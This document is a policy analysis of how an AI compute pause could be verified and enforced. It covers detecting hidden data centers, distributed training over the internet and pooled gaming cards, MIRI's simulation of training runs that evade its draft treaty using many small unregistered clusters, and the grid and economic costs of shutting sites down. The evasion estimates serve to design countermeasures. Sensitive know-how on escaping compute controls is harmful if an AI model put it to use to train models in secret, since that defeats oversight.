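The formula treats each person's decision to report as independent, which overstates the chance that inspectors get a tip-off. A state can make everyone less likely to report by choosing loyal people, watching them and frightening them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands. Western governments suspected this, particularly after an anthrax leak in 1979, but learned the program's real size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

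Interviews are a weak substitute for willing informers. The CIA and the NSA require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

Intelligence agencies have a better record. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about companies that might automate AI research in secret, lists foreign intelligence, leaks and huge energy needs among the reasons they could fail. Energy is a good reason for a project with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a weak one for a project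 with 10,000.

### How long secret nuclear programs lasted

Most published figures for how soon inspectors would find a hidden site are targets, not forecasts. MIRI's target is to find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, and Parshall's is two years. Nuclear history gives some idea of how quickly governments have found hidden sites in practice. The dates below are approximate.

| Secret nuclear work | Began | Became known | Years hidden | How it came out |
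|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2001 | 2002 | 1 to 2 | An Iranian opposition group |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| North Korea's enrichment hall at Yongbyon | 2009 | 2010 | 1.5 | North Korea showed it to visiting Americans |

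The median time to discovery is three years. If that held for all secret sites and the chance of discovery were constant over time, outsiders would find about 21 percent of them during a one-year pause and 37 percent during a two-year pause.

Five cases can't support a precise estimate, and they are biased toward programs that somebody found. Intelligence agencies may also have known more than these cases suggest, since American officials said they had known about Fordow for some time before the announcement. A pause would presumably bring much more searching. Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly visited places that governments had declared.

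The more important difference is that outsiders learned of the two Iranian plants and the Syrian reactor before they were finished, and so had time to respond. A hidden data center that already has its chips can start training on the first day, and 8,000 chips can reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

### Chips set aside before a pause

A site built during the pause would be a smaller threat. Someone would have to obtain new chips from factories that inspectors were watching, then build or convert a building and connect it to power. Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months from land clearing to the first operating building. At that pace, a site begun on the first day of a two-year pause would have only four months to operate before the pause ended. xAI installed the 100,000 chips of its first Colossus in an existing factory in about four months, but it did so openly and with ordinary deliveries.

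Anyone who set chips aside beforehand faces none of these delays. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that if governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. The search is also hardest then, because the register is incomplete and anyone who expected the pause has had time to prepare.

Starting chip records early might help governments more than training more inspectors to look for buildings. The world's stock grew by about 30 million H100e during 2026, by the earlier extrapolation. A cluster of 10,000 H100e is about one three-thousandth of that growth, so only records of individual chips could show that it was missing.

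## Training on pooled small clusters and consumer hardware

Chips missing from a register do less harm when they are scattered among many owners. Distributed training weakens this protection because it lets people in different places train one model together over the internet. They could also use home computers, which Buterin's proposed pause would not restrict.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

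Training adjusts a language model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of how much to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. If several groups of chips hold copies of the model and work on different text, they must average their gradients before the next step so that the copies stay identical.

A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training took roughly 235,000 steps, so over that connection it would take more than 5,000 years.

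Data centers avoid this problem with special wiring. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers, thousands of times faster than a typical home connection. It also notes that in ordinary training every chip waits for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop the run. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Home computers drop out far more often, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

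### How sites can train apart

DiLoCo, the method mentioned earlier, reduces how often sites have to communicate:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, using its own share of the text.
3. Each site sends the others the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
4. The sites average these differences, update the shared model and start again.

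With 500 solo steps per round, the sites communicate 500 times less often. In DiLoCo's experiments, this reduced the model's quality only slightly. Later versions also send data while the chips keep computing, so they spend less time waiting.

Sites can also send less data each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Every number took up 14 bits instead of 32, including 12 bits to record its position:

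compression = (4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

Each site kept the smaller changes it had not sent and added them to its next update. Because the sites trained alone for 30 steps per round, they exchanged about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. The machines pass intermediate results to each other at every step. *What is Agora?*, by Pluralis, a company that organizes public training runs, describes a way to compress those results 100-fold. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also reduced the memory each machine needs, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

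Adding sites brings diminishing returns, because copies of the model trained separately develop conflicting updates. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site.

### The largest runs so far

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was the first model with 10 billion parameters trained this way over the internet. The table shows how later training runs compare. Where developers did not publish the training compute, the table estimates it as 6 × parameters × tokens, a standard approximation in which a token is a word or fragment of text.

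| Model | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 at a time |
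| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five data centers |

Covenant-72B holds the record for compute. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for contributing to AI projects. The run started on September 12, 2025, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, and the model came out in March 2026. It did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark likewise compared it to a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

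The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A data center with 100,000 H100s could repeat Covenant-72B's training in 80 minutes to a little over three hours, based on the two effective speeds used earlier.

Larger models have appeared only in short demonstrations. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a two-day test on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B received. At that speed, training Orion on as much text as Covenant would take almost four years. *Bittensor This Week* (Victor) reports a demonstration of a 176-billion-parameter model on four machines but doesn't give the amount of text it processed.

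These runs also depended heavily on data centers. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, or about 20 H100e, which is enough to fall under MIRI's draft treaty. The roughly 17 participants active at any moment had about 340 H100e in total. Orion used data center chips too. If a pause shut down the cloud companies, it would remove most of the hardware these runs used.

Pluralis-8B is better evidence about home computers. Avraham and colleagues report that it achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a run on H100s in one place, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. But a snapshot of the project's dashboard in May 2026 showed that Pluralis itself was operating 92 percent of the compute. The whole network was about as fast as 29 H100s, and outside contributors supplied the equivalent of little more than two.

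Macs can also join pooled training runs. TAO Daily's *How IOTA is Turning People’s MacBooks Into a Global AI Training Swarm* describes a 13-day run with 815 participants, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

### How much further it could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought runs of that size were probably technically feasible, but doubted that anyone would gather enough chips for one this decade.

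Training compute has grown more slowly since INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B used eight times as much about 16 months later, or roughly fivefold growth a year, so it did not gain on the leading models. No larger run appears to have finished by December 2026. After Covenant's developers left Bittensor, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a far larger model. But the model the network produced that summer, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, had 10 billion parameters, and participants took turns improving it.

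Epoch AI concluded that training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on two other large networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion worth of equipment and buildings, and a similar investment in AI could pay for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

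The upper figure is based on what people might pay for, not on existing hardware, and new AI chips would be hard to buy during a pause.

Because the leading companies would stop during a pause, internet training would need to grow only about 1,000-fold to match the largest known runs of 2025. That would take 2.3 years at 20-fold annual growth, or four and a half years at the recent rate. Both are longer than Buterin's pause, though 2.3 years is only slightly longer.

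### MIRI's test of its own treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100e unregistered. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, examined what a well-funded developer could do with many clusters of that size. Rahman built a simulator based on published experiments and assumed that each site had a 100-megabit connection and could train for about two years.

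Every run loses useful compute in three ways. Having each site train alone between exchanges of updates loses about 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the updates loses about 1 percent. Averaging many separate copies of the model causes the largest loss and can leave as little as 15 percent of the useful compute. Runs that split the model between sites lose more because they also have to compress the intermediate results.

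Small sites can hold only small models, so developers train those models on far more text than is ideal. The last column of the table adjusts for this by giving the compute that a well-proportioned run in one place would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target | Sites | Useful share of the computing done | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one place, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty bans training | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
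| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 60% | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 26% | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The useful share rises again in the last row because pairs of sites split a model between them, which leaves fewer copies to average. But the chips then have to wait for data, and Rahman's figures imply that they would be idle more than 90 percent of the time. The run therefore takes about 75,000 H100e, whereas 1,600 to 4,000 at a single site could finish it in the same two years.

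Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as today's best, but the last column suggests a weaker conclusion. Even the $3.8 billion run would be about equivalent to GPT-4's training, although today's methods should make the resulting model considerably better than GPT-4. Rahman calls the adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more text than ideal, since developers often do this deliberately to make a model cheaper to run. However, the model in the last row would be trained on 51 times the ideal amount of text.

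The results for small numbers of sites are much more reliable than those for thousands. The experiments behind the simulator used at most 16 copies of a model, and models of at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolated from them to as many as 250 times more copies, and warned that the exact figures become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulator also assumes that developers have enough text to avoid repeating any of it. Still, two sites are enough to break the treaty's main training limit, and that result requires hardly any extrapolation.

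### A memory limit and other countermeasures

The treaty measured clusters only by speed, so sites with older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed could hold larger models without having to register. Rahman therefore proposes also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would shrink the largest model that fits in an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model.

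MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced the change in April and estimated that it would nearly double the cost of secret training. Rahman later estimated that it would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50 percent, to roughly $46 million. The added cost would not stop a state, but the extra sites may matter more, because each one needs equipment, a building and people who might talk.

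The wording of the memory limit could also affect which clusters must register. Rahman expects the limit not to cover rendering farms, because their graphics cards do not use high-bandwidth memory, the type found in AI chips. But MIRI's new definition refers to accelerator memory in general. If that includes memory on graphics cards, 54 Nvidia RTX 3090s, with 24 gigabytes each, would be enough to require registration.

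Rahman also rated five other measures:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
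| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Slowing internet connections to 10 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of a distributed training run of 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But governments would have to slow ordinary households' connections too, and a developer who can afford the chips can pay for a better connection.

Chip records are especially useful for detecting distributed training because it wastes so much compute. A developer has to obtain more chips than for a single cluster, and investigators could notice any of the extra purchases. Distributed training also involves more workers who could report it, which makes whistleblower programs more useful. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending such rewards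 to people who report illegal training.

If the register for Buterin's cut includes only the larger sites, the cut is more vulnerable to pooling than MIRI's treaty. Even with a threshold of 700 H100e, the low end of the range that a 90 percent cut probably requires, Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from adding sites implies that about 7 to 20 unregistered sites could together complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year. This is another reason to record every data center chip by serial number, whatever the size of the site.

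### Gaming cards

There is no census of gaming cards. Manufacturers typically sell roughly 30 to 50 million a year for desktop computers, and in 2024 Nvidia counted more than 100 million computers with its RTX cards, which have circuits for AI arithmetic. A reasonable guess is that 150 million cards in use today, including those in laptops, could do useful AI work.

Most gaming cards are much slower than the RTX 5090. A popular midrange card, such as the RTX 4060, has about 0.06 H100e. If the average is 0.07, all 150 million cards add up to about 10 million H100e, twice the 5 million left after a 90 percent cut. The 5 million doesn't include these cards, because Epoch AI's world total leaves out gaming cards.

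But few owners would take part. Folding@home peaked at about 280,000 graphics cards in 2020, when volunteers wanted to help with COVID-19 research. That is about 0.2 percent of 150 million. Payment attracts many more people. Shortly before Ethereum mining ended, the network was making about 900 trillion guesses per second at the puzzles that earned miners their rewards. At 30 to 60 million guesses per second per card, that is equivalent to 15 to 30 million cards, although specialized machines did some of the work. The lower figure is 10 percent of 150 million.

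Pooling 0.2 to 10 percent of gaming cards would provide 20,000 to 1 million H100e. The upper end is unlikely during a pause, because a training network would need a sponsor willing to pay millions of people for work that many governments had banned. Cryptocurrency mining software, by contrast, ran on almost any card and earned the card's owner money within days.

### Mining hardware

**Bitcoin machines** can't train models. Their chips do only one calculation, a hash, which turns a short piece of data into an unpredictable number. A miner keeps changing the data slightly until the number is low enough to win a reward. The circuits are fixed, so no software can make them multiply the large tables of numbers that training requires. The chips also have almost no memory, because each attempt uses only 80 bytes of data.

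Bitcoin mining sites are more useful for AI training than the mining machines. The Bitcoin network computes about 943 quintillion hashes per second, according to Epoch AI's source. Even if every machine were as efficient as the new ones that source describes, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts. At 1.6 kilowatts per H100 with cooling, that much power could run almost 9 million H100s. The owners would still need the chips, and most sites would need better cooling and faster internet connections. Some mining companies, including IREN, have already moved into AI data centers. Inspectors looking for undeclared compute should visit mining sites early because they already have the power supply.

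**Former Ethereum cards** are ordinary graphics cards, so some of them can train models. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and many owners sold their cards to gamers, so the estimate of 150 million already includes those cards. Other miners switched to different cryptocurrencies or went into cloud computing. CoreWeave started as an Ethereum miner, but its compute today consists of data center chips.

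If a tenth of the 15 million cards are still in mining farms or storage, they would total 60,000 H100e, assuming an average of 0.04 H100e per card. That average is generous, because many are older AMD models without AI circuits. Each card in a mining farm also worked alone, so the farms connected them through very slow links, and owners would have to rebuild the machines to train anything large.

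### Compared with the tenth left by a cut

| Pool | All of it, H100e | Might be recruited, H100e | Share of the 5 million left by a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 10 million | 20,000 to 1 million | 0.4 to 20% |
| Ethereum cards still in farms or storage | 60,000 | 0 to 60,000 | 0 to 1.2% |
| Bitcoin machines | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A 99 percent cut would leave 500,000 H100e, so in the extreme case home computers could supply twice as much compute as everything else still running.

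Much of that compute would be wasted in training. If 1 percent of gaming cards joined, a case between the extremes, they would provide 100,000 H100e. The cards run at half speed in the higher-precision arithmetic that training usually needs, which leaves 50,000. If owners make them available for eight hours a day, the average falls to about 17,000. At the 63 percent efficiency of Pluralis-8B, it falls to 10,500. The network would also need about 10,000 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, each spread over 150 cards, and Epoch AI estimates that using that many copies would reduce the network's value by another factor of six.

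Pooling 1 percent of gaming cards would be about as useful as having 1,750 H100s in one building. The pool could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, as much as GPT-4's training, and would need four and a half years to reach 10²⁶. With 10 percent of gaming cards, the same calculation gives about nine months to reach 10²⁶. Both cases are speculative, because even 1 percent is 1.5 million cards, and the largest of the runs above used about 1,700.

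Pools are better suited to improving an existing model through reinforcement learning, which needs less communication. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to create INTELLECT-2 by improving an open model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

A network of a million home computers would be very hard to keep secret, since its organizers would have to advertise for members. It may also have central points that governments can shut down. For example, Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and every machine that joined Pluralis-8B had to go through a single gatekeeper program. Developers could design networks without such weak points. Even so, for a one-to-two-year pause, a few dozen unregistered server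 rooms under one owner are a more serious danger than the world's gaming computers.

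## Switching data centers off and what it would cost

Once officials know where the chips are, the owners have to turn them off, keep them in working order for a year or two, and pay for buildings that earn nothing. A technician could idle a data center in seconds by opening its main circuit breakers. An orderly shutdown would probably take a few hours to a few days but would be easier on the equipment and the power grid.

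### How to shut down a site

1. Operators stop accepting new jobs. They let short ones finish and send users' requests to any site that governments allow to keep running.
2. Training programs save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume later. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this is roughly 10 terabytes, which a large site can write in minutes. Customers' files often share the building, so operators copy them elsewhere or leave the storage servers on.
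3. Technicians shut down the servers and the network switches, then cut power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.
4. Pumps and fans run until the chips have cooled. Dehumidifiers stay on afterwards, because moisture corrodes electrical contacts.
5. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the register, disconnect the racks and put tamper-evident seals on them.
6. The inspectors return without notice to check the seals and read the meters.
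7. When the pause ends, technicians test the coolant and the air, switch the racks on in batches and replace whatever has failed.

An abrupt stop would lose developers perhaps a few hours of training. They save their progress often because interruptions like those in Meta's Llama 3 run are routine. Governments could therefore cut the power without warning if they were fighting a runaway AI.

Sealing the racks is not a bottleneck either. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest systems holds up to 3,557 racks. If each rack takes five minutes to seal, ten inspectors would finish in about 30 hours.

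Backup generators are a bigger worry, because they let a site compute without drawing grid power. Running a gigawatt on diesel takes about 6 million liters of fuel a day, or 200 tanker loads, too many to hide. But 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 12,000 H100e of recent chips, needs only two tankers a day. Besides reading the grid meter, inspectors would have to seal the generators or measure their fuel use.

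### One or two idle years

Nobody appears to have mothballed an AI data center of this size, so the condition of one after two years switched off is partly guesswork. The chips should survive well in cool, dry air. If 2 percent of the computing equipment failed at restart, replacing the failed equipment would cost a one-gigawatt site about $600 million.

The coolant needs more attention. Many new servers pump a mixture of water and glycol through channels much narrower than a millimeter in metal plates on the chips. If the liquid stops circulating, the chemicals that prevent corrosion can break down and bacteria can grow, and the resulting debris may block the channels. Operators can either keep circulating and testing the liquid or drain the cooling loops, dry them and fill them with nitrogen. They would also drain outdoor cooling towers, where standing water can freeze or breed Legionella.

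Lead-acid backup batteries can suffer permanent damage within months if nobody charges them. Lithium-ion batteries keep better at about half charge. Operators normally run diesel generators every month, and the fuel starts to deteriorate after about a year. The industry standard requires a worn data center flash drive to hold its contents for only three months without power at 40 degrees Celsius, so owners would have to copy anything valuable to tape or hard disks.

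A well-kept idle site still uses some electricity. If pumps, dehumidifiers, fire alarms and lights took 1 percent of a one-gigawatt site's capacity, that would be 10 megawatts, enough to run 12,000 H100e. So a low reading on the main meter would not prove that every chip was off, and inspectors would need a separate meter on the racks.

### Effects on the power grid

Electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second. When a large load suddenly shuts off, power plants briefly produce too much, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage also rises, particularly near where the load was.

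At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire on a transmission line in Northern Virginia pulled loose. The grid's protective equipment isolated the line correctly, but data centers reacted to the disturbance by switching to backup power. According to PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., 2,970 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at first. That raised the voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts dropped off.

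*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM's total load fell by a net of about 3,800 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205, in 65 seconds. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. Operators ordered power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets North American grid standards, describes the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand in July 2024. Power Magazine reports that grid frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took four minutes to settle, while voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. About 1,260 megawatts of the demand stayed off the grid for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centers were involved and that such a surge could have led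 to blackouts.

Neither event caused one. PJM said in August that the 2026 event had no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when it was asking regulators for stricter rules, it called such events "serious threats" (PJM, 2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because the grid withstood the loss of 3,800 megawatts but might not withstand a much larger one.

PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites, not all of them for AI. If they all disconnected at once and frequency rose in proportion, it would reach about 60.24 hertz. Voltage would probably be harder to manage, because the two main clusters in Northern Virginia can together draw up to 6.4 gigawatts, and one site disconnecting can cause others to disconnect.

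The same loss would be manageable if it were spread over a day. PJM's demand normally changes by tens of gigawatts between a summer night and the following afternoon. With notice, operators could schedule fewer power plants and disconnect the equipment that raises voltage on busy lines. A shutdown order would therefore need to tell each site when to switch off, at least where many sites share a few lines. PJM has proposed requiring large computing sites to stay connected through minor disturbances, and it plans further rules on how fast they may change their demand. There would be no time for a schedule when switching off a runaway AI, so grid operators would have to prepare for a sudden loss of demand larger than the July event.

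The known large sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and about 46 percent of the compute, which suggests a worldwide total of roughly 34 gigawatts, or 44 with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI finds that sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so a 90 percent cut would remove about 24 to 32 gigawatts of demand, spread over many separate grids.

### The cost of idling one gigawatt

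Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn, which builds the servers, puts the figure at $47 billion for Nvidia's newest systems. Most of that money is spent before the site opens, so turning it off saves little.

Electricity is the main saving. Epoch AI assumes that a one-gigawatt site runs at 71 percent of capacity, uses 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

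1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.6 billion a year

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes a Bernstein analyst's higher figure of $1.3 billion, which assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners might not save even the smaller amount. A tariff that Ohio regulators approved in 2025, for example, requires new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they signed up for, whether they use it or not.

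The table estimates what the owner of a one-gigawatt site would lose in a year. The lifespans, the 7 percent return, and the use of Ohio's minimum payment everywhere are assumptions.

| Cost | Basis | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware loses value | $30 billion over 5 years | $6.0 billion |
| Buildings and other equipment age | $14 billion over 20 years | $0.7 billion |
| Lenders and shareholders go without a return on the site | 7 percent of $44 billion | $3.1 billion |
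| Electricity contract | 85 percent of $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $10 billion** |

The estimated cost of a site depends most on how long its hardware lasts. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a working site at $8.5 billion, but at $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Recent rental prices suggest the longer lifespans are more realistic. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that rate for October, about four years after Nvidia launched the chip. An H100 in constant use at $2.74 an hour earns $24,000 a year, close to what it cost new.

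How much value idle chips lose also depends on whether chip production continues during the pause. If chipmakers keep delivering better models, the idle chips will compete with many faster ones when they are switched back on. If production stops too, the idle chips will still be among the best available when the pause ends, and chipmakers will bear most of the loss.

Lost revenue gives a second estimate of the same loss. It should not be added to the costs in the table, because revenue normally pays for them. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle, $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, comes to $13 billion per gigawatt a year. At the H100's hourly rental price, a site with 1.24 million H100e would earn $30 billion a year, but this overestimates most owners' revenue, since newer chips generally rent for less per H100e and large customers negotiate discounts.

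A 90 percent cut would idle about 31 of the world's 34 gigawatts of IT power. At $10 billion per gigawatt per year, owners would lose around $310 billion a year, or $220 to $400 billion using Epoch AI's range of costs. The total power is also uncertain, and allowing for Epoch AI's confidence interval on how much compute its known sites hold widens the range to roughly $125 to $600 billion a year. A two-year pause would cost about twice the annual figure, before counting any chips delivered during the pause.

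Buterin thinks a pause button does developers little harm while it goes unused. Whether he is right depends on how likely investors think a pause is. If they see a 5 percent chance each year that governments will start a two-year pause, the expected loss is 5 percent of $20 billion, or $1 billion per gigawatt a year, which raises the cost of a site by about a tenth. At a 1 percent chance, the cost rises by about 2 percent, and Buterin is roughly right.

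### The wider economy

A pause would cost more than the loss from idle sites, because it would also remove most of the reason to build new ones. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, more than twice what the idle chips would cost their owners.

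They could not simply stop paying. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, puts the commitments of those four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion over the coming years. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion of this and Meta for over $800 billion. The commitments cover leases, construction, energy and equipment. Their cancellation terms would determine how the five companies and their suppliers split the loss.

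According to Epoch AI, investment in data centers and their hardware and networks made up 1.4 percent of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. That is about $440 billion a year. If this investment stopped, the economy would shrink by less than that, because the United States imports many of the chips and servers. The loss would still be serious, and would fall mainly on construction and electrical equipment.

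AI companies' own sales are small by comparison. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025 and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026, though both figures have grown since. More advertising revenue may be at risk. Google and Meta earned almost $500 billion from ads in 2025, and both use AI chips to choose which ads and posts people see. The cost of a pause would depend heavily on whether governments exempted those systems.

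A fall in share prices could spread the damage further. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and four of the five hyperscalers, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, or some $20 trillion. If a pause halved their value and households cut spending by 2 to 4 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $200 to $400 billion, about as much as the direct cost of the idle data centers. This is only an illustration, since foreigners own some of the shares and prices might recover once investors knew when the pause would end.

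### Who would pay

The hyperscalers own most of the chips and have profits from other businesses. Neoclouds are more financially vulnerable, since many borrowed heavily to buy their hardware. If an owner financed half of a $44 billion site with a five-year loan at 7 percent, it would have to pay $5.9 billion in the first year. It might receive no rent, because contracts often excuse both sides when a government order makes performance impossible. Its lenders would then share the loss.

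Utilities would have to recover the cost of power lines and plants from their remaining customers. In the area served by Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, data centers of all kinds account for 27 percent of peak demand.

Existing proposals give little detail about compensation. Buterin's essay does not say who would reimburse the owners. MIRI's draft treaty would compensate small owners, but it lets most large sites keep running and so avoids most of the cost. Governments have sometimes compensated other industries for shutdowns. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for closing their nuclear plants early, after its constitutional court ruled that they were entitled to some compensation. American courts, however, rejected most claims from businesses that governments had closed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

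Paying only for registered chips would give owners a reason to declare them. Covering the costs in the table would take about $8,000 per H100e a year. That would satisfy many law-abiding owners, but it is a third of what an H100 would earn in a year at October 2026 rents, and rents would probably rise sharply once 90 percent of the supply was gone. Anyone willing to break the law could earn far more by running chips in secret.

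### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China's 2021 shutdown of bitcoin mining is an example of how this can happen. The central government called for a crackdown in May, and provincial governments closed mines over the following weeks. Mining had used about 1.1 percent of the country's electricity in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). That is an average of roughly 9 gigawatts, about a third of what a 90 percent AI cut would remove.

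*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) found that the world's hashrate, the total speed of all bitcoin miners, dropped 38 percent in June. That roughly matched China's earlier share, which suggested that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. The lowest daily reading, 57 exahashes (EH, billions of billions of guesses) per second on June 27, implies a much deeper fall, but daily readings depend partly on luck.

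The table combines figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) and, for 2026, Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Some of the speeds are calculated from the published shares.

| Date | China's reported share | China, EH/s | World, EH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 34.3% | 41 | 120 |
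| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 188 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 943 |

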